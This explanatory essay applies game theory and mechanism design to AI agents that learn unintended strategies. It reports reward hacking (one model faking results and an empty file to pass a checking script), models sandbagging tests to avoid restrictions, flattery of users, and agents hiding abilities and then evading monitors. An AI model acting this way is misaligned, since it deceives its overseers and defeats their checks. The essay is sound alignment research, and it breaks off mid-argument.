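# Game-theoretic approaches to AI agents that do what their designers did not intend

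## Games, learning agents and incentive-compatible rules

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists, biologists and other scientists have used it since. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* allows for outcomes that "might have been intended by none of the agents". This makes the theory useful to AI researchers, because modern AI systems learn their behaviour instead of following a programmer's instructions line by line, and they sometimes learn behaviour that nobody wanted.

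In this literature, the *principal* is the person or organisation an AI system acts for, and often also its designer. The *agent* is the AI system that chooses the actions, whether or not it shares the principal's aims. An *unintended strategy* is a way of acting that the agent's incentives favour but its designer did not want. Researchers who use game theory look for the reason the incentives favour such a strategy, and then for a change to the rewards, the rules, the learning algorithm or the agent's objective that would stop them favouring it. Another approach is to find unintended strategies and train them away case by case.

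### Games and equilibria

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs. A strategy is a plan for every situation in which the player might have to move. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A player's *best response* is a strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

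Suppose two coding agents on the same project must each pick a file format for the data they exchange, without seeing the other's pick. Format A suits the job better than format B, but either works if both agents use it. This is a standard game called Hi-lo, and its payoffs are shown below, with Agent 1's first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 uses A | Agent 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
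| **Agent 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent 2 uses A, agent 1 earns 10 by using A and nothing by using B, so A is its best response. The same is true for agent 2 if agent 1 uses A, so "both use A" is an equilibrium. "Both use B" is also an equilibrium, because although each agent earns only 1, either would earn 0 by switching alone.

Well-informed players who reason about the table would surely both choose A, but agents that only adjust to experience may not. If agent 2 has so far chosen A in a fraction *p* of cases, agent 1 can expect 10*p* from A and 1 − *p* from B, so B is the better choice whenever *p* is below 1/11. Two agents that start with a strong habit of choosing B will therefore reinforce each other's habit.

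A little coordination would solve the problem in Hi-lo, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is harder. The police hold two partners in crime, and each must decide whether to confess. If both keep silent they get a payoff of 3 each, and if both confess they get 2 each. If only one confesses, he gets 4 and his partner gets 0. Confessing gives a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), which makes it a *dominant strategy*. Both therefore confess, and both do worse than if they had kept silent. A prior agreement to keep silent would not help, since each would gain by breaking it, so the payoffs themselves would have to change.

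### What training rewards

A learning agent is a system whose way of choosing actions changes with experience. Developers of large language models first train them to predict text and then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a program, a person or another model scores the attempt. The training algorithm then makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, and this process repeats many times. Because the adjustment depends only on the score, training reinforces a high-scoring method the designer never thought of just as it would the intended one. Reward functions are often imperfect proxies for the real objective, and models frequently learn to exploit the difference, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). This is usually called *reward hacking*, which means scoring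 well on the reward or evaluation without doing what it was meant to measure.

In game-theoretic terms, training searches for a best response to the reward. It may stop at a strategy that is merely good, and what the agent learned may not carry over to new situations. Even so, finished models seem to show a tendency towards whatever earns reward. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and initial training but then went through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Because all of their later training differed, the gap cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. A high rate is not inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no shortcuts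 on the standard tasks, although models with rates near zero did worse on harder versions.

### Where unintended strategies come from

One source of unintended behavior is a reward that omits something the designers want. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to build a machine-learning model in five steps and report how well it performed. The checking script verified that the report contained three performance figures and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, worked out that it never loaded the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file, which passed every automated check. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models with no training on the tasks likewise earned high visible reward while doing poorly on safety objectives that the reward left out. Better checks can help. Closing off the shortcuts in Thaman's benchmark removed 88%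 of the exploits without lowering the success rate. But better checks may not eliminate the problem, since Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, derive neglect of whatever the evaluation misses as an equilibrium rather than a bug that can be patched.

An agent may also hide what it can do or what it wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites tests in which models deliberately scored low after experimenters told them that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of knowledge. This can happen even when the test measures the right thing, because the agent knows something the principal does not and its answer affects how the principal will treat it. Such behaviour need not be planned. If developers retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, they leave in place the misbehaviour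 they fail to detect.

Finally, several learning agents can together produce behavior that nobody asked for. Suppose the principal in the file-format game rewards both agents for what it actually wants, the value of the finished project, and neither agent hides anything. They can still settle on format B. Retraining only one of them to use A makes the result worse, because the pair earns nothing while the other still uses B. Inspecting each agent separately would not reveal the problem, because it lies in the combination of the two.

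### Choosing the rules

Game theorists usually take the rules of a game as given and work out what the players will do. In *mechanism design*, the designer starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that will bring it about when players pursue their own ends. Such a set of rules, called a *mechanism*, is fixed in advance and turns reports and actions into permissions, payments or rewards. In *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) give the example of two agents that each want as much of a cake as possible and a human who wants it divided equally. Without a rule, the agent holding the knife takes the whole cake. If the agent that cuts must choose second, it does best by cutting equal halves. The human then gets an equal division even though the agents are still greedy. The stated aim of *Economic Theory and Game Theory*,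 a research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is to steer strategic AI agents towards good equilibria in this way.

The cake rule is easy to find because the designer knows what both agents want, but designers usually don't know this. Economists call an agent's private preferences, abilities and information its *type*, and much of mechanism design concerns rules that get agents to reveal their types.

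The classic example is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Suppose a company has one free hour on a fast computer, and several AI agents bid for it on behalf of different principals. The company wants the hour to go to whoever values it most, but only the bidders know their values. Each agent submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Take an agent to whose principal the hour is worth 70. Its gain depends on its own bid and on the highest bid among its rivals:

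| Agent's bid | Highest rival bid: 30 | Highest rival bid: 50 | Highest rival bid: 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 (truthful) | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 40 | 20 | −20 |

Bidding 40 loses the hour when the agent could have had it for 50. Bidding 100 changes the outcome only when a rival has bid 90, and then the agent pays 90 for something worth 70. No other bid beats the truthful one in any column. This holds in general because the agent's bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. If the hour is worth *v* and the highest rival bid is *h*, winning brings *v* − *h*. That is a gain exactly when *v* exceeds *h*, and a bid of *v* wins in exactly those cases, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

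In an auction where the winner pays its own bid, an agent that bids its true value gains nothing by winning. To profit, it must try to bid just above its strongest rival, which means guessing what the rivals will do. The second-price rule removes the need to guess, but it does not protect the company from bidders who agree among themselves to keep the price down.

### Incentive compatibility and the revelation principle

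A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if honest reporting is each agent's best choice. The stronger form, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, requires honesty to be at least as good as any lie whatever the other agents do, as it is in a second-price auction. The weaker form, Bayesian-Nash incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty be best on average, given the agent's beliefs about the others' types, and provided that the others are honest too. Any mechanism that meets the stronger condition also meets the weaker one.

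In one variant of a first-price auction, bidders report their values and the auctioneer bids half the reported value for each. Suppose there are two bidders, whose values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100. If the other bidder is honest, a bidder with a value of 70 who reports 70 bids 35, wins with probability 0.7 and has an expected gain of 0.7 × 35 = 24.5. Reporting 60 would bring 0.6 × 40 = 24, and reporting 80 would bring 0.8 × 30 = 24, so the honest report is best. But if the other bidder always reports 20, a report of 21 wins at a price of 10.50, while an honest report wins at 35. A principal who relies on the weaker property, that honesty is best when others are honest, therefore depends on the behaviour of every other agent in the system.

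AI agents act as well as report information, so an agent could report honestly and then ignore its instructions, or lie and then disobey. For this setting, Bergemann and colleagues call a mechanism incentive compatible only if the agent's best choice is to report honestly and then obey.

The auction that halves reports also illustrates the *revelation principle*, a central result of mechanism design, which states that if a mechanism can produce an outcome in equilibrium, some incentive-compatible mechanism can produce it too. In an ordinary first-price auction between the same two bidders, bidding half one's value is an equilibrium. The modified auction does the halving itself, so it reaches the same result with honest reports. The same method works for any equilibrium of any mechanism. The designer writes the players' equilibrium strategies into the rules, and an agent then has no reason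 to misreport its type, because the rules already do what it would have done for itself. A designer therefore needs to search only among incentive-compatible mechanisms, and if none of them achieves the goal, no mechanism does.

The principle assumes *commitment*, the power to fix one's rules in advance and be believed. An agent that expects the principal to change the rules after hearing its honest report has good reason to lie. The principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others, as in the file-format game. Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the principle for AI agents. They require only that the desired behaviour be an equilibrium, and leave to future work the stricter requirement that it be the only one, which might also deter collusion among agents.

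### What "preferences" means for an AI system

All of this assumes that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. Whether a language model does depends on what "prefer" means, and the literature uses the word in two ways.

On one reading, preferences are a description of coherent behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson redefined utility as, roughly, whatever an agent's choices consistently make more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theorists like this definition because it covers a bee or a firm as well as a person, and makes no claim about inner states. The choices must be consistent, because an agent that picks X over Y, Y over Z and then Z over X has no ranking to describe. Wang and Huang adopt this position in their model, which requires only that an agent's observed behaviour look as if it maximises something, whether or not it literally does.

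On the other reading, preferences are shorthand for what training reinforces. Saying that the model "wants" the reward means that developers rewarded certain actions and those actions became more likely.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the one they chose. More capable models made fewer circular choices, which is some evidence that their preferences are coherent. But some of the models' preferences are hard to trace to any reward. The models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when the work was tedious than when it was creative, although developers often reward models for doing tedious work. They also strongly favoured questions that invite the kind of text they produce when free to write anything. Outsiders know little about the rewards companies use, so they may not be able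 to rule out that rewards produced these preferences.

Models' preferences are also coherent only in some cases. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested eight models on trade-offs involving matters such as shutdown, deletion and oversight. Of 48 combinations of model and topic, only 5 showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The models date from 2025 and the scenarios differed greatly from everyday tasks, but a principal would most like to know an agent's preferences about shutdown and oversight.

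*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the most awkward result for mechanism design. The researchers worked out how each of seven models ranked outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The rankings were highly coherent and predicted 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred the result 77% of the time when the prompt simply urged the models to try hard.

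So a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still not work toward the ones it ranks highest. The experiment covered only rewards promised in a prompt, not rewards used in training, where the algorithm changes the model whether or not the model cares about the reward. A principal who sets rewards during training can rely on reinforcement, but one who offers a finished model a bargain needs separate evidence that the offer changes what the model does.

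## How a partial reward leads an agent to neglect part of its task

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied partial rewards in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which begins with a dispute over teachers' pay. Reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics replied that teachers would then drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests measure badly. The critics preferred a fixed salary, and the paper presents a model in which they can be right.

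### Effort moves to what the principal can measure

In the model, an agent divides its effort among several tasks. This effort benefits the principal but is a burden to the agent. The principal cannot see the effort, only noisy measurements of some of its results, and pays the agent a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit of measured performance. The principal sets the rates expecting the agent to choose the effort that is best for itself at those rates.

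Suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only task 1. If the agent puts some effort into both, the best rate for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more costly as the agent does more, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The denominator lowers the rate when measurement is noisy (σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (r). The numerator accounts for how rewarding task 1 affects task 2. If the tasks compete for the agent's attention, C₁₂ is positive, and effort that the reward attracts to task 1 comes partly out of task 2. The principal should therefore pay less for task 1 than it is worth, and sometimes nothing. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the principal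 should pay more.

In the most extreme result, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work is worth nothing. The contractor will work some hours without a bonus and does not mind how they are divided between punctuality and care. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to spend all the hours on finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage. This result depends on the contractor's willingness to do some work for no extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong rewards for the first set do not take effort away from the second.

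### Wang and Huang's theorem

Wang and Huang carry this model over to AI. An agent's output has N qualities, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, which for an AI system means computation. More effort on a quality improves it, with diminishing returns. The principal values the output at the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by a weight wᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with different weights:

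- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it misses

Here rᵢ is the weight that the evaluation puts on the quality. Wang and Huang call λ the alignment gap. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's own aims, drives the agent's behaviour. They propose to estimate it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

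Their main proposition is that whenever λ is above 0 and the evaluation misses something, the agent puts less effort into the missed qualities than the principal would like, and the principal gets less value than the same effort could have produced. (If the best plan gives some quality no effort at all, the shortfall on that quality can be zero.)

The proof uses the fact that an agent dividing its effort optimally earns the same from the last unit of effort on every quality, since otherwise it would shift effort to a quality that earned more. Suppose the agent gave a missed quality as much effort as the principal wants. It values that quality at only 1 − λ of its true worth, and every covered quality at a larger fraction. To equalize the returns, it would have to put more effort into every covered quality than the principal wants. The total would then exceed the budget, so the missed quality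 must get less effort than the principal wants.

Suppose the principal values two qualities equally (w₁ = w₂ = 1), each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The principal prefers a 50/50 split, which yields √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.414. The evaluation rewards only quality 1, with weight 1, and the alignment gap is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for quality 1 and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 for quality 2. Because each quality is the square root of effort, the agent's best split is proportional to the squares of its weights, or 1 to 0.25. The agent therefore spends 80% of its effort on quality 1, and the value to the principal falls to √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342, a loss of about 5%.

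The table shows this case and four variants. D is Wang and Huang's *distortion index*, the agent's weight on a quality divided by the principal's weight on the same quality.

| Reward on quality 1 | Reward on quality 2 | Alignment gap | D₁ | D₂ | Effort split | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 80/20 | 1.342 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 99/1 | 1.095 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 69/31 | 1.387 |
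| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 50/50 | 1.414 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50/50 | 1.414 |

AI makes the index practical to use. An employer can rarely work out how a bonus scheme weighs each part of a job, but developers can compute how a reward model's score responds to each quality, because the model is a program. If they also ask experts how much each quality matters, they can rank the qualities by D before deployment and monitor those with the highest and lowest values. For example, human raters often struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a wrong but pleasing one. A reward model trained on their ratings then gives too much weight to user satisfaction, and Wang and Huang's theory predicts that the agent will flatter users.

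However, they incorrectly state in one corollary that a covered quality gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1, and too little when it is below 1. In the first row of the table, D₁ is exactly 1 and quality 1 gets 80% of the effort instead of 50%. In the third row, D₁ is only 0.75 and quality 1 still gets 69%. Because the effort budget is fixed, whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others', so developers should compare the indices with each other and not with 1.

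In the last row, removing the reward altogether restores the ideal split. This case corresponds to the fixed salary, but I wouldn't read it as advice to train without rewards.

In the model, the agent's concern for the principal's aims and its total effort are both fixed, so a reward can only misdirect that effort. In practice, developers rely on rewards to produce much of that concern and much of the agent's ability.

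### Does evaluation fall behind as agents gain tools?

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools such as search engines, code interpreters and email. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent used it properly. Pairs of tools add more, because the agent may pass the output of one wrongly to the other. If a fixed fraction of all pairs interact, the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. Each check requires some minimum amount of resources, so if the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than that, the share of qualities covered falls towards zero.

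Suppose every pair of tools interacts and the developers can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools there are 55 qualities and 50 checks, which cover 91% of them. With 100 tools there are 5,050 qualities and 500 checks, which cover 10%.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but each assumption is open to doubt. Wang and Huang defend quadratic growth by ruling out the case in which no tools interact, because combining tools would then be pointless. But each tool could plausibly interact with only about five others, however many tools there are. In that case, 100 tools would produce about 350 qualities rather than 5,050, and a budget that grows in proportion to the number of tools could keep up.

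The assumption about cost is weak if one check can cover many interactions. For example, the result of testing whether a finished product works depends on every tool the agent used to build it. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator. But in their formula, the agent's effort depends on whether and how much the score rises with each quality, not on the number of scores. In the fourth row of the table, the agent would still split its effort evenly if the evaluation reported only the sum of the two qualities. The difficulty is building an overall score that responds to every quality in the right proportions.

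Finally, the argument assumes that effort on covered qualities does little for the others. Economists call tasks complements when effort on one makes effort on another easier, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) draws a parallel with the way the qualities of an AI system's output depend on each other. Careful reasoning, for instance, may improve both accuracy and coherence. In the worked example, imperfect carry-over of this kind can remove the neglect, although Wang and Huang hold that it can only reduce it. If a quarter of the effort spent on quality 1 also counts towards quality 2, the loss shrinks from 5% to about 2%. If half counts, the loss disappears, because the principal, like the agent, would then want all the effort spent on quality 1.

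Whether coverage really falls is therefore an empirical question. Wang and Huang suggest testing this by giving the same model more and more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates, but they report no experiments. They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that more capability could then leave the principal worse off.

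### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that it is routinely impossible to write a complete reward, for the same reasons that people cannot write complete contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Contract writers cannot think of every circumstance, and thinking and drafting cost money. Some things they care about are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Similarly, reward designers overlook side effects, economise on engineering, and want some things that no known training method can teach. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should treat misspecified rewards as normal and ask which incomplete reward is best.

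A designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly measure whether it is considerate to other drivers. Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests that it may then be better to weaken the reward for arriving quickly, because a strong one could lead the car to neglect being considerate.

Human contracts have gaps too, but mostly work anyway. Suppose a company pays someone for each box moved across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The worker walks around the vase, even though the contract does not mention it. A robot with the same terms as its reward function knocks it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the worker acts differently because the real contract includes implied terms, which come from courts, customs and other people's opinions. The worker can work out in advance what these would require, and expects a breach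 to lead to damages, a lost job, a bad reputation or a bad conscience.

They conjecture that any robust solution needs agents that can consult the surrounding norms as people do. Writing these norms into the reward would be as hopeless as writing the complete contract. A general rule against disturbing things would also fail, since nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients. Today's language models were trained on a great deal of text about how people treat vases, so they may be able to predict the implied terms. But the worker keeps to the contract because of the penalty as well as knowledge of the terms, and an agent whose training reward ignores the vase loses nothing by breaking it.

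### When neglect becomes catastrophe

The losses in the worked example are mild. Even an agent that cared only about the reward would deliver a value of 1 out of a possible 1.414, because neglect leaves quality 2 at zero and no lower. Losses can be much larger when pursuing the reward destroys something the principal already had. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward usually goes with real quality early in training, but this connection fails once the model starts producing unfamiliar kinds of output. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Several papers from 2026 examine when this failure is disastrous.

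*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two railway switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. Training gives the agent the right values for the first three settings but a value of 1 for the collision. If the agent optimises hard enough, it will always choose the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, an error about a single state is enough to allow this kind of failure. The more states people consider perfect, the more errors it takes. The theorem shows that such a set of values exists among those that pass the test, but it does not show that training is likely to produce one.

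Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent to make it safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its objective. They compare its results with two benchmarks. One is the value of a policy chosen in ignorance, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is the value of the world after a highly capable agent has optimised an arbitrary objective, which they expect to be far lower. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two. Their main theorem is that an agent stays above the threshold only if

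information in the objective ≥ (1/p) × D

The left side is the number of bits of information the objective contains about what the designer wants. On the right, p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is large when optimising an arbitrary objective almost never gives an acceptable result. Roughly, D is the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, and 1/p is the number of safe outcomes the designer must list so that at least one is achievable.

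Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive. They suggest that, for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might include millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If the threshold is 0.5, arbitrary optimisation scores about 0.01 and p is one in a million, the formula gives a requirement of about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or individual outcomes are much harder to reach.

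The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, but people and reward models generalise all the time. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, but their argument assumes that if one outcome in a group is unreachable, all of them are. A broad group such as "the power grid keeps running" may be reachable almost everywhere, which would make 1/p small.

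Their result about limited agents is more encouraging. No matter how few bits the designer can convey, some objective within that limit does better than the harmless benchmark, provided that a penalty keeps the agent close enough to harmless policies and that some of those policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. It does not specify how strong the penalty should be. The theorems cover only objectives fixed in advance, so they don't show how much it would help for the agent to treat its objective as uncertain and keep learning about it.

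A later paper by the same researchers, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), redefines the upper, harmless benchmark as the value of deploying no agent, and the lower benchmark as the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that breaks a vase falls slightly below the upper benchmark, and an agent that undoes most of what people have built falls close to the lower one. Researchers can use these benchmarks in future theorems to distinguish minor damage from disaster, which they cannot do by comparing an agent's performance with the best possible result.

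### Choosing the reward by anticipating the response

Developers already use the kind of penalty that Goldilocks' law calls for. When they optimise a language model for a reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model before this optimisation. But the penalty also preserves the base model's biases. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of reward as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then gives its best response. The leader is whoever provides the reward model, and the follower is the language model. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal is also a leader, because the principal sets pay rates with the agent's reaction in mind.

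Suppose the base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the leader uses these values as the rewards, at a moderate strength, the frequency of the neutral answer rises to only 23%, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the leader instead exaggerates the difference by setting the rewards at 0 and 3, the neutral answer appears 69% of the time and the user's average value rises to 1.69.

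Unlimited exaggeration would push the model into reward hacking or incoherent text, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward. They prove that the best reward under a cap gives the maximum to every response that the user values above a threshold and zero to every response below it. The threshold equals the average value that the user ends up with, because making a response more common raises the average only if the response is better than average. They estimate the threshold, which differs from prompt to prompt, by sampling responses from the base model. They then replace the sharp step from zero to the maximum with a smooth curve so that small errors near the threshold matter less.

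They tested the method on two sets of prompts with two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct. Public reward models stood in for the user's values and steered the text as the model wrote it, without retraining. With a steering method called ARGS, which scores candidate words one at a time, the shaped reward gave the best average score in all four combinations:

| Model and prompts | Base model | ARGS, unshaped reward | ARGS, shaped reward |
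|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Shaping also helped a second steering method on Qwen. On Llama that method failed even with the unshaped reward, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. To check that the higher scores reflected better answers, they had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts. It rated the shaped version at least as good as the unshaped one in 67% of cases on average. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often shaping produced a better answer.

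A separate test supports capping the reward. Strengthening an uncapped reward raised the reward model's scores, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base model's fell below 40%. This drop did not occur with a tight cap.

Shaping corrects for the base model's influence, not for anything missing from the reward. The theorem assumes that the leader already knows what the user values, and if the reward model omits a quality, the shaped reward omits it too. Other researchers change the rewards during training, for example while a solver and an auditor learn against each other, but here the leader sets the reward once for each prompt. Wang and colleagues partly tested what happens when the leader is wrong about the user, by steering with one reward model and grading with another. Shaping still scored higher than the unshaped reward in all three pairings. The gain was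 smallest, from −4.58 to −4.52, for a pair of reward models that disagreed 40% of the time about which of two responses was better.

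## Getting an agent to reveal its abilities and follow instructions

A principal who sets rewards has to predict how the agent will respond, which depends on the agent's abilities and preferences. Developers learn about these mainly by testing the agent, but it may score low on purpose if the results affect how developers treat it. Bergemann and colleagues work out what a principal can achieve in this position. They extend their framework to several agents that score one another, compete through linked rewards or monitor each other, but most of the central ideas appear in the single-agent case.

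### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

In this framework, an agent's type has four parts: the actions it can carry out, its preferences over results, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how good its information will be when it acts. The state is whatever determines which action is right, such as the flaw that needs fixing in a piece of software.

An agent can understate its abilities on a test but cannot overstate them. For example, a good programmer can fail a programming test on purpose, but a bad programmer cannot pass it. Bergemann and colleagues write t ⊵ t′ when type t can pass every test that type t′ can pass, so t can pretend to be t′. In the standard case, this holds when t can carry out every action that t′ can and has information at least as good.

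The theory assumes that the tests are sound, so it does not apply to tests that an agent can cheat on. An agent that cheats, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in Thaman's benchmark, can fake the ability the test is supposed to measure.

The principal and the agent interact in four steps:

1. The agent reports a type, which may be its own or any other that it can imitate.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan, which specifies an action for each piece of information the agent might receive.
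3. The agent privately receives a signal about the state.
4. The agent chooses any action it can carry out, whether or not the plan recommends it. It gets its own payoff from the result, plus a reward that depends on its report and its action. An infinitely negative reward stands for a prohibition.

Here, a "report" can be a test score, an answer in an interview, an action the agent submits for approval, or a record of its behaviour during a trial period.

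The principal must commit to the recommendations and rewards before the first step. This is a strong assumption, since a company that publishes rules linking test results to deployment can also rewrite them. The economics newsletter Knowledge Problem objects that the model leaves out who has the authority to change the rules when circumstances change. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static and leave to future work the case where principals revise the mechanism after seeing what the agent does.

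### Why honesty and obedience go together

Consider an agent that can reach the internet although its principal wants it to work offline. The principal closely monitors agents that show this ability in testing and does not monitor the others. The agent's payoffs might be as follows:

| | Works offline | Uses the internet |
|---|---|---|
| **Shows the ability** | 5 | 0 |
| **Hides the ability** | 4 | 8 |

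If the agent shows the ability, it does best to obey, because the monitor would catch disobedience. If it intends to obey, it does best to be honest about the ability, perhaps because able agents get more interesting tasks. But it does even better by hiding the ability and then disobeying, which Bergemann and colleagues call a *double deviation*. A principal will miss this if they check only that an obedient agent gains nothing by lying and that an honest agent gains nothing by disobeying. Bergemann and colleagues' definition of incentive compatibility therefore compares honesty followed by obedience with every combination of a lie and a way of acting.

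A principal could try to close this gap by prohibiting internet use for every agent that claims it can't use the internet, and an honest agent would lose nothing. But a principal can enforce a prohibition only on actions it can observe and tell apart from others, so the same paper classifies mechanisms by how precisely the principal can measure the action and the state.

In the classical revelation principle, every type can usually claim to be every other type, and the mechanism chooses the outcome. In the new version, an agent can claim only the types it can imitate, and the mechanism recommends a plan that the claimed type must be able to carry out and the agent must choose to follow. As in the classical proof, the designer writes the agent's equilibrium strategy into the rules. If an agent could gain by lying to the new mechanism, it could have gained in the original mechanism by sending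 the other type's message. It could have sent that message because a type that can imitate another can do anything the other can do to prove itself.

### Which policies rewards can induce

A policy assigns an action to every combination of type and signal. Bergemann and colleagues study rewards that depend on the agent's report and action but not on the state. They show that two conditions determine whether such rewards can induce a given policy.

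One condition concerns obedience. Suppose a coding agent privately learns whether a bug is small or large, and the principal wants it to patch small bugs and rewrite the code for large ones. The agent prefers rewriting in both cases, by 3 units if the bug is small and by 5 if it is large. A penalty of 4 for rewriting solves the problem, since the agent will then rewrite only when the bug is large. But if it prefers rewriting by 5 for small bugs and by 3 for large ones, no penalty works, because any penalty that stops it from rewriting for small bugs also stops it for large ones. The general condition is

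Σₖ [U(aₖ, sₖ) − U(aₖ₊₁, sₖ)] ≥ 0

for every cycle of signals s₁, s₂, …, in which the last signal leads back to the first. Here aₖ is the action that the policy prescribes after signal sₖ, and U is the agent's own expected payoff before rewards. In words, the agent's total payoff must not rise if each signal leads to the action meant for the next signal in the cycle. Rewards do not appear because both sides of the comparison contain the same actions, so their rewards cancel. In the example, the sum is −3 + 5 = 2 when a penalty works and −5 + 3 = −2 when none does.

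The condition for honesty has the same form, with types in place of signals:

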